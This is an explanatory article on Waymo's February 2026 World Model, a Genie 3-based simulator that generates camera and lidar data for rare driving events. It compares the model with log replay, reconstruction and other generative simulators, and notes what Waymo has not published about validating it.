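# Simulating never-seen rare events with the Waymo World Model for robotaxi safety testing

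## What Waymo announced in February 2026, and the terms it rests on

The Waymo World Model is a driving simulator that generates artificial sensor data for road scenes, including scenes no Waymo car has recorded. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, introduced it on February 6, 2026. The company built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Alphabet's AI laboratory Google DeepMind that turns a text prompt into a photorealistic world a user can move through. Waymo wants to test its driving software on events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, which are impractical to wait for and unsafe to stage.

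### What a Waymo car senses and does

A robotaxi is a taxi with nobody at the wheel. In *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, Compton (2026) counted 14 cities with Waymo's service, including Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which had begun to open in September. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) cited state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. At that rate, an event that happens on one ride in a million occurs once or twice a month in California alone. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the very many kinds of rare event that together matter for safety.

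The Waymo Driver is Waymo's name for its self-driving hardware and software. The sixth generation of the hardware has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. A lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. According to Waymo's August post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the geometry of the scene, while cameras supply details that only an image can capture, such as the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign. Radar tracks speed and keeps working when heavy rain, fog or dust blocks a camera's view.

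The software combines these readings into a picture of the objects around the car, predicts where each may go, and computes a path for the car. A separate validation layer then checks the path against physical limits and traffic law. A slower component, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, handles scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes may be clear, so a car guided only by geometry would drive straight past, but the slower component can signal it to turn around or take another route. This component should be most useful in rare events, for which Waymo has the fewest recordings to test it on.

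### Logs, simulators and the closed loop

Each drive produces a driving log, which records the sensor data and the vehicle's motion. A simulator is a program that feeds the driving software artificial or replayed surroundings and moves a virtual car according to the software's commands. Waymo has worked with simulators for years. Its *Simulation City* (2021), which announced an earlier simulator, said that the uses of simulators include training new models, validating new software, preparing for rare events, and re-running real fatal crashes with the Waymo Driver in place of a human.

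The simplest kind of simulation replays a log, and an example shows a flaw in this method. Suppose a Waymo car was travelling on a freeway at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with another car 40 metres behind it at the same speed, when a third car cut in ahead. The Waymo car held its speed and nothing happened. Engineers now replay the log with new software, which brakes for the cut-in at 5 metres per second squared.

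In an open-loop simulation, nothing around the tested car reacts to what it does. The follower therefore keeps its recorded speed, closes the 40-metre gap in four seconds, and hits the tested car. The crash is an artefact of the simulation, since almost any real driver would have braked too. Waymo compares the method to stepping into a video replay, in which the traffic moves but is "completely indifferent to your actions."

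In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users respond. If the simulated driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, that driver stops ten metres short. This result is more sensible, but it depends on a reaction time that somebody chose or a model learned. With a reaction time of a second and a half, the driver needs 45 metres but has only 40, and crashes. Closing the loop therefore removes one error but makes the result depend on how faithfully the simulated people behave.

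A closed loop also needs new sensor data. Once the tested car has braked, its cameras and lidars are in places where the recorded car's never were at that moment, and the log holds no images from there. One way to supply them is a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will unfold, given what has been seen and what actions are taken. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, offers a comparison with language models: where those predict the next word, a world model predicts how space and physical forces will evolve. For driving, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) sets out the ingredients more exactly, and they amount to a probability distribution over the next observation:

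$$p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t},\ a_{\le t},\ c)$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ is everything observed up to time $t$, such as camera images and lidar returns, and $a_{\le t}$ is the tested car's actions up to then. The term $c$ is anything else the engineers fix, such as a map or the positions of other road users, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters the model learns in training. To run a test, the simulator draws the next observation from this distribution and passes it to the driving software, which steers or brakes in response. The simulator then adds the new observation and action to the history and repeats the cycle.

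The model has learned whatever physical regularities it has, such as that trucks are solid and wet roads are slippery, from data rather than from rules in the formula. Older simulators follow scripted rules. The model's mistakes can also accumulate, because each generated observation becomes part of the history used to generate the next one. Waymo acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that quality is harder to keep stable the longer a simulation runs.

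### The announcement

Waymo announced the model in a company post, *The Waymo World Model*. The post opens by stating that the Waymo Driver had travelled nearly 200 million "fully autonomous" miles, meaning on public roads with no human driver, and billions more in virtual worlds. The virtual figure is unclear because Waymo was running simulations long before this model existed and does not say what share of those miles, if any, came from the new simulator.

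Waymo's main argument in the post is that most simulators in the industry learn only from driving their owners have recorded, while Genie 3 has learned from an enormous and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as images, in the form that Waymo's sensors would return. The February post concerns Genie 3, but Google DeepMind has since moved on to Genie 4, which Gangwar described in October 2026 as a research preview for selected testers.

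Waymo sorts its demonstration scenes into three groups. The scenes of extreme weather and natural disasters show light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a drive out of a raging fire. The rare and safety-critical events are a reckless driver leaving the road, a car with furniture balanced precariously on its roof, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the street. The third group shows unusual things on the road, including an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, a pedestrian in a T. rex costume, and a car-sized tumbleweed.

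These scenes differ in what they could test. Snow on the bridge changes how everything looks and perhaps how well the tyres grip, but the car should still drive carefully along the lane. The furniture on the roof matters mostly if it falls, and then the test depends on how accurately the fall is simulated. It is not obvious what good driving would be in the tornado scene. Waymo also doesn't say which scenes show never-seen events, meaning events that appear nowhere in its fleet's driving logs. The tornado and the elephant are its stock examples of events too rare to capture at scale, but the fleet has probably encountered a badly loaded car in nearly 200 million miles of driving.

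Besides the clips, the post has interactive viewers, including one for the elephant scene, that let visitors rotate the generated lidar points. It says engineers can control a scene through the tested car's driving inputs, the layout of the road and its traffic, and text prompts. It also shows ordinary video from Norway, Utah and Death Valley that the model has converted into what a Waymo car's sensors would register there. For longer scenes, Waymo reports a more efficient variant of the model with a "dramatic reduction in compute", but gives no figure.

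In one clip, the Waymo Driver evades a vehicle coming the wrong way. The simulation first follows a real event, then switches to images and lidar data generated by the model. This is a more modest use of the model than the elephant scene, and possibly a more dependable one, because it starts from something that was recorded.

The post describes multi-sensor output that includes camera and lidar data, but it does not mention the car's six radars. Waymo may well handle them in some other way. The omission matters most for the storm and fire scenes, where a real car would rely on radar more than usual because, Waymo says, it is the sensor that works in rain, fog and dust.

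### The simulator's place between Driver and Critic

The new model has a role in a scheme that Waymo set out in a December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, noted that the post followed bad publicity over incidents in which pets had died. A spokesperson denied that the post was a response and said Waymo wanted to give AI researchers a closer look at its technology.

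The scheme has three parts. The Driver drives both in the simulator and on the road. The Simulator generates the situations in which Waymo trains and tests the Driver in closed loop. The Critic is a set of models that grades the driving, picks out doubtful behaviour from simulated and real trips, and checks whether a fix has worked. Waymo uses the grades as rewards and penalties to train the Driver further. It releases a new version only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

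According to the December post, one model, the Waymo Foundation Model, powers the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. For each, Waymo first trains a large version, too big to run in a car or across hundreds of millions of simulated miles, and then trains a smaller one to reproduce its behaviour. In February Waymo called the World Model the component that generates the simulated environments, but did not explain how a simulator built on Genie 3 fits together with the Foundation Model. If all three parts derive from one model, they may share its blind spots: the Driver might misread an object that the Simulator also draws wrongly and the Critic overlooks. A simulator built on a different model might reduce that risk. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on the safety of such systems, described the general worry to Axios in *Robotaxis are learning to drive in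 an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

### What Waymo has not published

The February post contains no measurements of the simulator. It gives no error rate for the generated camera or lidar data and does not compare any generated event with a real one of the same kind. Waymo does not disclose how many generated scenes it uses, whether they serve mainly to train the Driver or to test it, or what counts as a pass. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also found no benchmark results or independent evaluations in the announcement. Waymo's cars had failed to stop for parked school buses in Austin, and a power cut had disrupted its San Francisco service in December. A spokesperson declined to say whether the company had simulated either kind of event, but said that the model "can simulate virtually any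 scene," according to TTNews' *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026).

Waymo appears to have published no such measurements in the ten months since. It came closest later in February, when it told Axios that internal benchmarks show the model "embodies the highest level of realism to date," but it gave no figures and did not describe the benchmarks. The August post argues for closed-loop simulation in general and mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, but does not report how closely the generated scenes match real ones. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives safety statistics for more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March, but these measure the Driver rather than the simulator, because they compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on real streets.

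A disclosure from June bears more directly on what would count as a pass. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) reports on ReD, Waymo's simulated human driver. *Waymo invente un “conducteur humain virtuel” pour tester ses voitures autonomes* (Servan, 2026) describes ReD as a careful person against whom the company evaluates its cars. ReD could provide a pass mark if the Driver had to do at least as well as the careful human in the same scene. This would suit the freeway cut-in better than the tornado, because there is plenty of evidence on how attentive people brake for other cars and very little on how they drive near a funnel cloud.

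### What a passed test would have to mean

Good-looking video does not settle any of this. *World Models* (2026), a research survey, lists as an open question how much, if at all, photorealistic generation improves a car's planning beyond providing more training data. Waabi, a competitor that also relies on simulation, considers a simulator realistic if the tested system drives in it much as it would in the real world. Waabi claims a score of 99.7% on this measure, using its own method of pairing simulated runs with real ones. That is Waabi's figure for its own simulator, not Waymo's, but the definition is useful. Never-seen events are hard to check this way because a paired test needs a real run, and Waymo has none for the elephant.

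Suppose the Driver meets the generated elephant, slows down and stops at a decent distance. For this to count as evidence of safety, the simulated lidar points would have to resemble a real elephant's in the respects that affect the Driver's software. The elephant would also have to move like a real one, and the virtual car would have to need as much road to stop as a real car. Someone would need good grounds for deciding that stopping was correct, and the result would have to hold for more than this one elephant in this one street. Waymo could check some of these conditions separately against recordings of other animals and other stops. That leaves open what must be true of the rest and how anyone could find out.

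## Why recorded driving cannot supply the rarest tests

Waymo begins its case for the World Model by claiming that most simulation models in the industry "are trained from scratch based on only the on-road data they collect." This seems to imply, though Waymo doesn't say so, that those models cannot produce events their owners' fleets never encountered, and that a model that starts from Genie 3's varied videos can.

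A simulator can sometimes produce what its owner never recorded, either because an engineer drew it by hand or because the software combined pieces of several recordings. The argument that recorded driving cannot supply the rarest tests tacitly assumes otherwise, so how well it holds depends on the kind of simulator and on what is missing from the logs.

### Replayed logs and hand-built worlds

Waymo's argument applies best to log replay, since a replayed log contains only what happened, and very little of what happens is unusual. *HelloWorld* (2026), which describes a driving world model, gives figures for one fleet of seven-camera cars. The fleet's pool held about 1.9 million 40-second clips, or some 21,000 hours. Of these clips, 82.8% were tagged "straight road" and 69.9% were tagged "daytime". The team kept every clip with a rare tag, such as a tunnel, an animal or standing water, and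 discarded most of the routine ones. This raised the share of rare material almost fourfold. But selection can only increase the share of events already in the logs, so it can't supply an encounter with an elephant if no clip shows one.

By 2017, Waymo was working around this limit with a simulator named Carcraft, which The Atlantic described in *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*. Carcraft had begun as a tool for playing back scenes from the road. By the time of the article, 25,000 virtual cars were driving 8 million miles a day through models of Austin, Mountain View and Phoenix, and engineers were placing invented cars, cyclists and pedestrians in their path. An engineer could set a range for each road user's speed and arrival time, and the software would run all the combinations. One four-way stop yielded 800 scenarios this way.

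Waymo could already simulate objects that its cars had never recorded, but most Carcraft runs skipped object recognition. The simulator gave the driving software a pedestrian's location directly, without images or laser points to interpret. An elephant in such a test is a labelled box, so the test can show whether the car plans a sensible path around something large and slow, but not whether it would detect the elephant or mistake its legs for four pedestrians.

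The Atlantic's reporter asked Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's vice president of engineering, about oil slicks, weird birds and "general craziness". Dolgov replied that Waymo could simulate them, but wondered how far it was worth improving the simulator's fidelity for such cases when physical tests might give better value. Waymo ran physical tests at Castle, a former air force base in California's Central Valley, and had added about 20,000 scenarios from them to its simulator. Staff there staged encounters using props and colleagues playing the other road users, which works well for a basketball rolling into the road but hardly at all for a tornado.

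Other hand-built simulators do produce sensor data. The best known is CARLA, an open-source simulator that runs on a video game engine. Yang, Chai and colleagues (2020), in *SurfelGAN*, a paper with several Waymo authors, noted that people had modelled CARLA's buildings, plants, vehicles and pedestrians by hand. The simulator offered only two towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of drivable road. Adding an elephant means modelling its shape, skin and walk, and for lidar also specifying how its hide reflects laser light. This is feasible for one elephant, but the long tail consists of a great many different things, and each would need the same work. The sensor data also tends to look artificial without further work, so if the Driver misses the hand-made elephant, its engineers may not know whether the software or the rendering is at fault.

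### Reconstruction, and what happens off the recorded route

Reconstruction avoids most of the manual labour. Engineers build a 3D model of a real street from a log, then render it from positions the recorded car never occupied. Yang and colleagues' software divides the scene into 20-centimetre cubes and places a small textured disc wherever the lidar hit a surface. A neural network then turns the patchy rendering of these discs into an image that resembles a photograph.

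The researchers tested the generated images by running an ordinary vehicle detector on them. The detector scored 0.620 on images from the recorded viewpoints and 0.619 on real photographs, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers moved and turned the virtual camera, the score fell to 0.574 for the smallest displacements and 0.488 for the largest, which began at about two metres if the camera didn't turn. The network also did poorly on surfaces the lidar had never reached, such as the upper floors of tall buildings.

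Waymo's February post criticises a newer technique, 3D Gaussian splatting. This represents a scene as a large collection of soft-edged ellipsoids, each with a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing angle. To colour a pixel, the program sorts the ellipsoids that cover it from near to far and blends them:

$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k\,\alpha_k \prod_{j=1}^{k-1}(1-\alpha_j)$$

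Here $c_k$ is the colour of the $k$-th ellipsoid and $\alpha_k$ is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets past all the nearer ellipsoids. The program starts from a rough arrangement and adjusts it until the rendered images match the recorded ones. In simplified form, it looks for the set of ellipsoids $\mathcal{G}$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{F} \lVert R(\mathcal{G}, P_i) - I_i \rVert$$

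where $I_i$ is the $i$-th recorded frame, $P_i$ is the position and direction of the camera that took it, and $R$ is the rendering step. The sum runs only over places where the recorded car actually was. An ellipsoid that looks right from the recorded lane and wrong from the next one therefore costs nothing, and the far side of a parked van may be missing altogether. *Driving View Synthesis on Free-form Trajectories with Generative Prior* (2024) makes the same point about fitting a scene to a single drive: a good fit along the route isn't enough to produce good views away from it.

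Measuring how badly a reconstruction renders views missing from its source footage requires real photographs of those views. Han, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, found them in public datasets where cars had driven the same street several times. They fitted a scene to drives in some lanes and compared its renderings with photographs taken from another lane. The score for plain Gaussian splatting on a standard measure of image match fell from 21.4 to 16.4 decibels, so the squared pixel error roughly tripled. When the test car took a different route through a junction, the error roughly quadrupled.

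Some of that loss may come from changes in light or traffic between drives. But the score fell by a similar proportion when the researchers fitted scenes to a car's front and rear cameras and tested them on its side cameras, so light can't be the whole explanation. They also tried a method that uses an image-generating model to help fill gaps. It nearly eliminated the drop on the side cameras but did no better than plain splatting on lane changes.

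These weaknesses persisted at the time of Waymo's announcement. In January, *EVolSplat4D* (2026) compared several methods with the camera shifted sideways by one and three metres. It found blur and distortion in two established methods, and its own method lost background quality at three metres. An American freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so even the larger shift was less than a full lane change.

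Waymo is right about the flaw in reconstruction, which matters especially for rare events. Reconstructions work best when the simulated car stays on the recorded line, as it does when it brakes in its lane. But emergencies tend to make cars swerve, and a car that swerves around a lion leaves that line. Companies can patch the images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a generative driving simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, one version of which cleans up reconstructed frames.

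All of this concerns the tested car's route, but adding the lion is a separate problem. Reconstruction allows some mixing of logs. Yang and colleagues extracted 46,786 vehicles from recordings and could place them anywhere, though a pedestrian stayed frozen in the pose of a single lidar scan. They could not extract an animal that no car had scanned.

### Models that learn only from driving

Generative models don't need a separate 3D reconstruction of each street. The clearest match for Waymo's description is *GAIA-1* (2023), a world model from the British self-driving company Wayve. According to the survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024), Wayve trained it on 4,700 hours of driving in London between 2019 and 2023. If such a model has learned what buses look like and what rain does to a street, it can generate a bus in the rain on a street that never existed. It has no similar basis for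 generating an elephant, because elephants rarely appear in London traffic.

Wayve has responded by gathering more driving data. *GAIA-2* (2025) covers Britain, the United States and Germany. GAIA-3, released in December 2025, has 15 billion parameters and was trained on ten times as much data. Autonomous Vehicle International describes that data as spanning several continents, vehicle types and driving conditions, which suggests it is driving footage rather than general video. Two research systems, GenAD and Vista, were instead trained on driving videos from the internet, according to the review of the field in *VehDyn* (2026). This weakens one part of Waymo's argument, because a company can use driving footage from outside its own fleet, and people with dashcams have collectively recorded far stranger events than any one company's cars.

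### Who had already started from general video

Waymo qualified its claim with "most", and The Decoder kept the qualifier. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) instead reported that until recently the industry had "relied entirely" on training data from real cars and real situations. That is wrong, because Waymo was simulating invented traffic in Carcraft by 2017 and in 2021 listed training new models among the uses of its simulators.

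NVIDIA published a method for adapting a general video model to driving thirteen months before Waymo, in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). The company collected about 20 million hours of video and cut about 100 million training clips from it. Driving made up only 11% of the mix, less than the 20% for "nature dynamics", and the rest included people walking, hands moving objects and footage from first-person cameras. NVIDIA then trained the model further for particular uses, including multi-camera driving scenes. It proposes that developers test driving software in such a model, including in environments they couldn't otherwise reach, but acknowledges that it has no experimental results for that use. The paper is a precedent for how Waymo built its simulator, but it doesn't show that tests in such a simulator can be trusted.

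Others followed before Waymo's post. In November 2025, Ali, Fidler and colleagues (2025) presented the next Cosmos models in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, again with driving among the applications. In January 2026, Rahimi, Gerard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *MAD* that adapting general video models to driving had shown promise but typically required massive amounts of driving data, and they proposed a more efficient method.

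Waymo's statement about "most" simulators may still be true, but the company gives no count, and outsiders can't easily check what its rivals use internally. The HelloWorld team later started from a Cosmos model and gave the same reason as Waymo, that training only on annotated driving data limits the variety of scenes. Fleet recordings supplied only 35.1% of the examples in its first training stage. Most of the rest was ordinary video, such as walks through cities and camera tours of houses.

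A simulator built on such a base still needs driving logs. NVIDIA built OmniDreams by training Cosmos on 21,000 hours of driving, and Waymo said in December 2025 that there was "no substitute" for its experience on real roads, as TTNews reported. A general base also doesn't guarantee that the finished simulator can handle a strange object. OmniDreams generates video from a first image and a map that marks every moving object with a box. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that when the developers edited an uncommon animal or object into the first image, the video often showed artefacts and inconsistent motion, because the model had learned to rely on the boxes and the map had none for the added object.

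The developers fixed this by training another version with some of the boxes randomly removed, so that it had to learn how things move from the images. Inserted objects then moved plausibly, though the evidence is a set of example pictures, not a measurement. So a video model that has specialised in traffic can retain broad knowledge that doesn't show in its output. Waymo's elephant clip suggests that its model can still generate elephants after specialising, but a selected clip can't show how often it fails.

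### Three kinds of missing event

"Never seen" covers at least three situations, and general video doesn't help equally with all of them.

The simplest case is an unseen object, such as the elephant. The logs contain no information about its shape or how it walks, and rearranging the traffic in them can't add any, but videos from outside the fleet show both. Waymo's argument is strongest here, and Waymo is no longer the only company generating such scenes. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker, shows generated tigers and horses on the road. It also reports good scores for video quality, but those come from nuScenes, a public collection of ordinary driving, so they don't measure the quality of the animal scenes.

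A combination of conditions may be missing from the logs even when each condition has been recorded. Waymo's simulated clip of a palm-lined tropical street under snow is an example, if its fleet has recorded palms in one city and snow in another. HelloWorld classes a tag as rare when no more than 10,000 of its roughly 1.86 million usable clips carry it. If tunnels, animals and standing water each appeared in 10,000 clips and occurred independently, about 54 clips would show an animal in a tunnel. The expected number that also had standing water would be 0.3, so there would probably be no recording of all three together, despite thousands of clips of each.

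Broad video is useful for simulating new combinations of familiar things, but it is less essential than for things absent from the fleet's recordings. Carcraft was already combining familiar road users in new ways in 2017, and a generative model trained only on driving can do this with weather and streets. For these combinations, engineers most need control over the parts. Some of Waymo's scenes are only partly unfamiliar. The pedestrian in the T. rex costume has an outline that is probably new to the fleet, but the person inside should cross the road much like anyone else.

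The last kind is a familiar danger that leads to a crash no car has recorded. Crashes are rare enough that even common types may be absent from a fleet's logs. An Autonomous Vehicle International article on GAIA-2 puts the American rate at one crash per 535,000 miles, with 0.064% of crashes involving a tree. These figures imply one tree collision per 840 million miles or so, several times the distance Waymo has driven without a human driver. Near misses are far more common, so a model trained on logs has many examples of dangerous situations developing but very few that end in a crash.

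Waymo was working on this problem well before Genie. Its 2021 simulator, Simulation City, generated entire journeys, from a 20-minute taxi ride across San Francisco to an 11-hour truck run from Phoenix to Dallas. Waymo built it from more than 20 million autonomous miles plus outside material, including federal crash data and studies of how ordinary people drive. The 2021 post gives the example of a tailgater at an intersection. A randomly chosen recorded tailgater will probably brake in time, so the simulator also had to produce distracted drivers who braked too late. Waymo said in the post that Simulation City could create realistic, risky scenarios the Driver had "never encountered before", but it didn't describe how it had checked their realism. Waymo (2023) still described Simulation City as a realistic in-house environment when it released Waymax, a lightweight simulator for researchers.

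General video might help, since the internet has plenty of crash footage, but Waymo hasn't said how much of it Genie 3 was trained on. Driving world models also tend to generate scenes that end safely. In the tailgating case, the simulator already has the car, the road and the intersection, but it lacks a realistic account of how late a distracted driver brakes and how often that happens. The crash records Waymo was using in 2021 are probably a better source for that than general video.

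## How the model turns video knowledge into camera and lidar data

Genie 3 generates video from a single viewpoint. The Waymo Driver needs simultaneous images from several cameras and lidar returns that match them, and both must change when the car brakes or steers. Waymo says it adapted Genie 3 to produce this data through "specialized post-training", meaning further training of a general model for a particular use. Waymo has not published the model's architecture, training data or loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimise). The conference slides *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) show a "generative world decoder" inside the Waymo Foundation Model but do not mention the World Model. Other developers' detailed descriptions of similar simulators show how such a system can work, though Waymo's may work differently.

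### Genie 3 and its successor

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported that Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second at 720p. It generates frames one at a time, each based on the prompt, the previous frames and the user's latest action, such as turning left.

Unlike Gaussian splatting, Genie 3 keeps no 3D model of the scene and relies only on its earlier frames. Even so, in one of DeepMind's examples, the trees beside a building leave the view and look the same when they return. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that this visual memory reaches back about a minute and that worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. In a driving test, a parked truck might therefore change colour or disappear if the car drove round the block and came back two minutes later.

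Several of Genie 3's listed limitations would matter when simulating roads. Accurately modeling interactions between several independent agents remains a research problem, and busy junctions involve many such interactions. Text is often legible only when the prompt supplies the words, so a generated road sign might be gibberish. Genie 3 also can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Waymo's further training may have reduced these problems, but the company hasn't said by how much. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, a product page for Genie 3, lists training autonomous vehicles as a use.

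Genie 4, which followed in October 2026, relies on models from Google's Gemini family to keep a chain of events coherent. *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives the example of a stove fire, which should produce smoke, then set off the sprinklers, then make people react. A driving simulator could use the same ability to make traffic brake when a sofa falls off the roof of a car ahead.

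It is less clear that Genie 4 can sustain longer scenes. Gangwar said its limit is two minutes, double Genie 3's. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page says "around a minute of continuous interaction", and the Genie 3 announcement had already given a figure of a few minutes. The doubling probably refers to the public version of Genie 3, which is how 虎嗅网 reports it.

Waymo does not appear to have said whether it uses Genie 4. DeepMind's page lists filmmaking, interactive learning and robotics as applications, but not driving. Switching to Genie 4 would probably take some work, because Waymo would have to repeat its lidar training on the new model.

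### Sampling the next observation

In the general formula for a world model, the term $c$ stood for anything else the engineers fix. Waymo's description implies two such inputs, a layout of roads, signals and other road users, $\ell$, and a text prompt, $w$, which gives

$$o_{t+1} \sim p_\theta\left(\,\cdot \mid o_{\le t},\ a_{\le t},\ \ell,\ w\right)$$

The symbol $\sim$ denotes a random draw, and $o$ and $a$ are the observations and the car's actions, as before. The last three terms correspond to the three controls Waymo gives its engineers. Because the draw is random, the same inputs can produce different scenes, such as one where the elephant walks on and another where it stops in the lane.

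*HelloWorld* uses a version of this formula. Its model generates a short block of frames together and fixes them before starting the next block, so later frames can't alter earlier ones. Its action input is the virtual car's path, not the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel. If the driving software brakes on a snowy bridge, a separate program has to calculate how far the car slides, and the world model only generates the view from wherever the car ends up.

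Waymo says its simulator follows "specific driving inputs", but doesn't say whether these are pedal and steering commands or positions on the road. If they are commands, the model has to predict how the tyres grip snow, which it can only have learned from recorded examples. If they are positions, another program calculates the grip, and Waymo has said nothing about that program.

### How a diffusion model learns from video

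Most current video generators use diffusion, a method that trains a network to remove noise. DeepMind did not say in its announcement whether Genie 3 works this way, although 虎嗅网 reports that the research team describes Genie 4 as a combination of language models and a diffusion model. *HelloWorld* and *Xiaomi Auto World Model* both use a form of diffusion called rectified flow.

Training starts with a real clip. An encoder compresses the clip into a smaller array of numbers, $x_0$, and the training program blends this array with random noise, $\epsilon$:

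$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

At $\sigma = 0$ the array is clean, and at $\sigma = 1$ it is pure noise. The network $v_\theta$ receives the blend, the noise level $\sigma$ and all the conditions, written together here as $c$: the earlier frames, the car's path, the layout and the prompt. It has to output the direction that leads from the clean clip to the noise, which is $\epsilon - x_0$. The loss is the average squared error of that output:

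$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,\sigma}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The average runs over clips, noise samples and noise levels. The program generates something new by starting from pure noise and moving against the predicted direction in small steps. The full version of HelloWorld takes 20 steps. A decoder then turns the result into images.

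This procedure avoids a problem with predicting the next frame directly. Suppose elephants in a given situation step left half the time and right half the time. A network that minimises the squared error of the frame itself would output the average of the two, a smeared elephant in the middle.

A simplified example shows how diffusion avoids this. The choice is a single number, +1 for left and −1 for right, and halfway through denoising ($\sigma = 0.5$) the blend is 0.6. That could come from +1 with a noise value of 0.2, or from −1 with a noise value of 2.2. For standard bell-curve noise, the first explanation is eleven times as likely, so the predicted direction leads mostly towards +1 and the animal steps left. With different starting noise, it could have stepped right.

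If training works well, generated elephants step left about as often as elephants in the training videos. Those frequencies may not match those on real roads, because people are more likely to film and share an elephant that charges a car than one that ignores it.

A company can adapt a general video model to driving without changing the loss. It continues training with new clips and new conditions, and what the network learned about elephants stays in its parameters unless training on the driving clips overwrites it.

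### From one camera to a whole car

*HelloWorld* carries out this adaptation in three stages, ordered by how much suitable data exists. The first stage mixes general footage with driving footage, because software can estimate the camera's path for a great deal of ordinary video. It treats each of the car's seven cameras as a separate video. The second stage uses synchronised recordings from the fleet and adds connections between the images from neighbouring cameras. The output weights of these connections start at zero, so they change nothing at first and training brings them in gradually, which should limit the damage to what the network has already learned. The last stage adds maps and boxes that mark other road users, which exist for only part of the fleet's recordings.

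The generated views must be consistent across cameras. An elephant that walks out of the front view must enter the side view at the right size and in the right place. HelloWorld tested this by matching points between neighbouring images and measuring how far they lay from where the geometry of the two cameras required. The average distance was 1.7 pixels in real video, compared with 3.5 pixels in the final model's video when generation began from a real frame and 4.2 pixels when it didn't.

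Waymo describes scenes like its elephant encounter as entirely synthetic, so they presumably resemble the second, harder case. Waymo doesn't say how many of the car's 13 cameras its simulator covers.

### Lidar returns from an animal no Waymo car has scanned

Most generative world models work mainly with images, according to *World Models*. Lidar data can be made to resemble video by storing it as range images, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. *CrossLiDAR* (2026), a paper on generating lidar data, describes the range images in Waymo's public research dataset. The top lidar's images have 64 rows and 2,650 columns covering the full circle, or up to 169,600 distances in each sweep. In the side lidars' images, many pixels hold no valid distance.

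At that resolution, neighbouring columns are about 7 centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres. An elephant's leg 40 centimetres wide would fill five or six columns at that distance and about three at 60 metres. Waymo's current cars carry different lidars, so the exact numbers will differ, but the model has only a few columns per leg to show four separate legs instead of one solid block.

The fleet's logs pair camera images with lidar scans from the same moment, so a network trained on enough pairs can learn how a surface's appearance relates to its distance and shape. Much of this relationship holds for any solid object. That is the best reason to expect a network to generate a decent scan of an elephant without having trained on one. But the network may instead have learned shortcuts tied to familiar objects. If nearly every large grey object in the training data was a truck, for example,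 it may give the elephant a truck's flat back.

Distance is hard to infer from a single image because the image alone does not determine an object's size. An elephant three metres tall and 30 metres away looks the same size as a calf half that height at 15 metres, but the lidar distance to the elephant is twice as long. The point where the animal's feet meet the road helps to distinguish the two cases, as does a second camera.

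General video helps much less with scale. HelloWorld could recover the camera's path from such footage only up to an unknown factor, so a given movement might be ten centimetres or ten metres. It divides each of these paths by its typical step length and marks them to distinguish them from paths measured in metres. Only the fleet's recordings provide true distances in metres, and Waymo's recordings presumably include no elephants.

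Lidar returns also depend on properties that ordinary video doesn't capture. Automotive lidars use infrared light, and hide that looks dark grey to a camera may reflect infrared strongly or weakly. Some pulses never come back, so HelloWorld's lidar format records separately whether a pulse returned and how far it travelled. If the format gave missing returns a made-up distance, the network would have to learn from one number both whether a surface exists and how far away it is. A separate part of the network predicts the strength of the return.

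HelloWorld generates the camera images first, then uses a second diffusion model to denoise a lidar sequence conditioned on the seven finished videos. During training, the team also decodes this sequence into distances and penalises geometric faults, such as points that float in the empty space between an object and its background, which could fill the gaps between an elephant's legs. Generating the lidar from the images keeps the two closely matched, but any fault in the images carries over to the lidar. *World Models* describes another system, UniWorld, that learns a shared representation of camera and lidar data. Waymo has not said which approach it uses.

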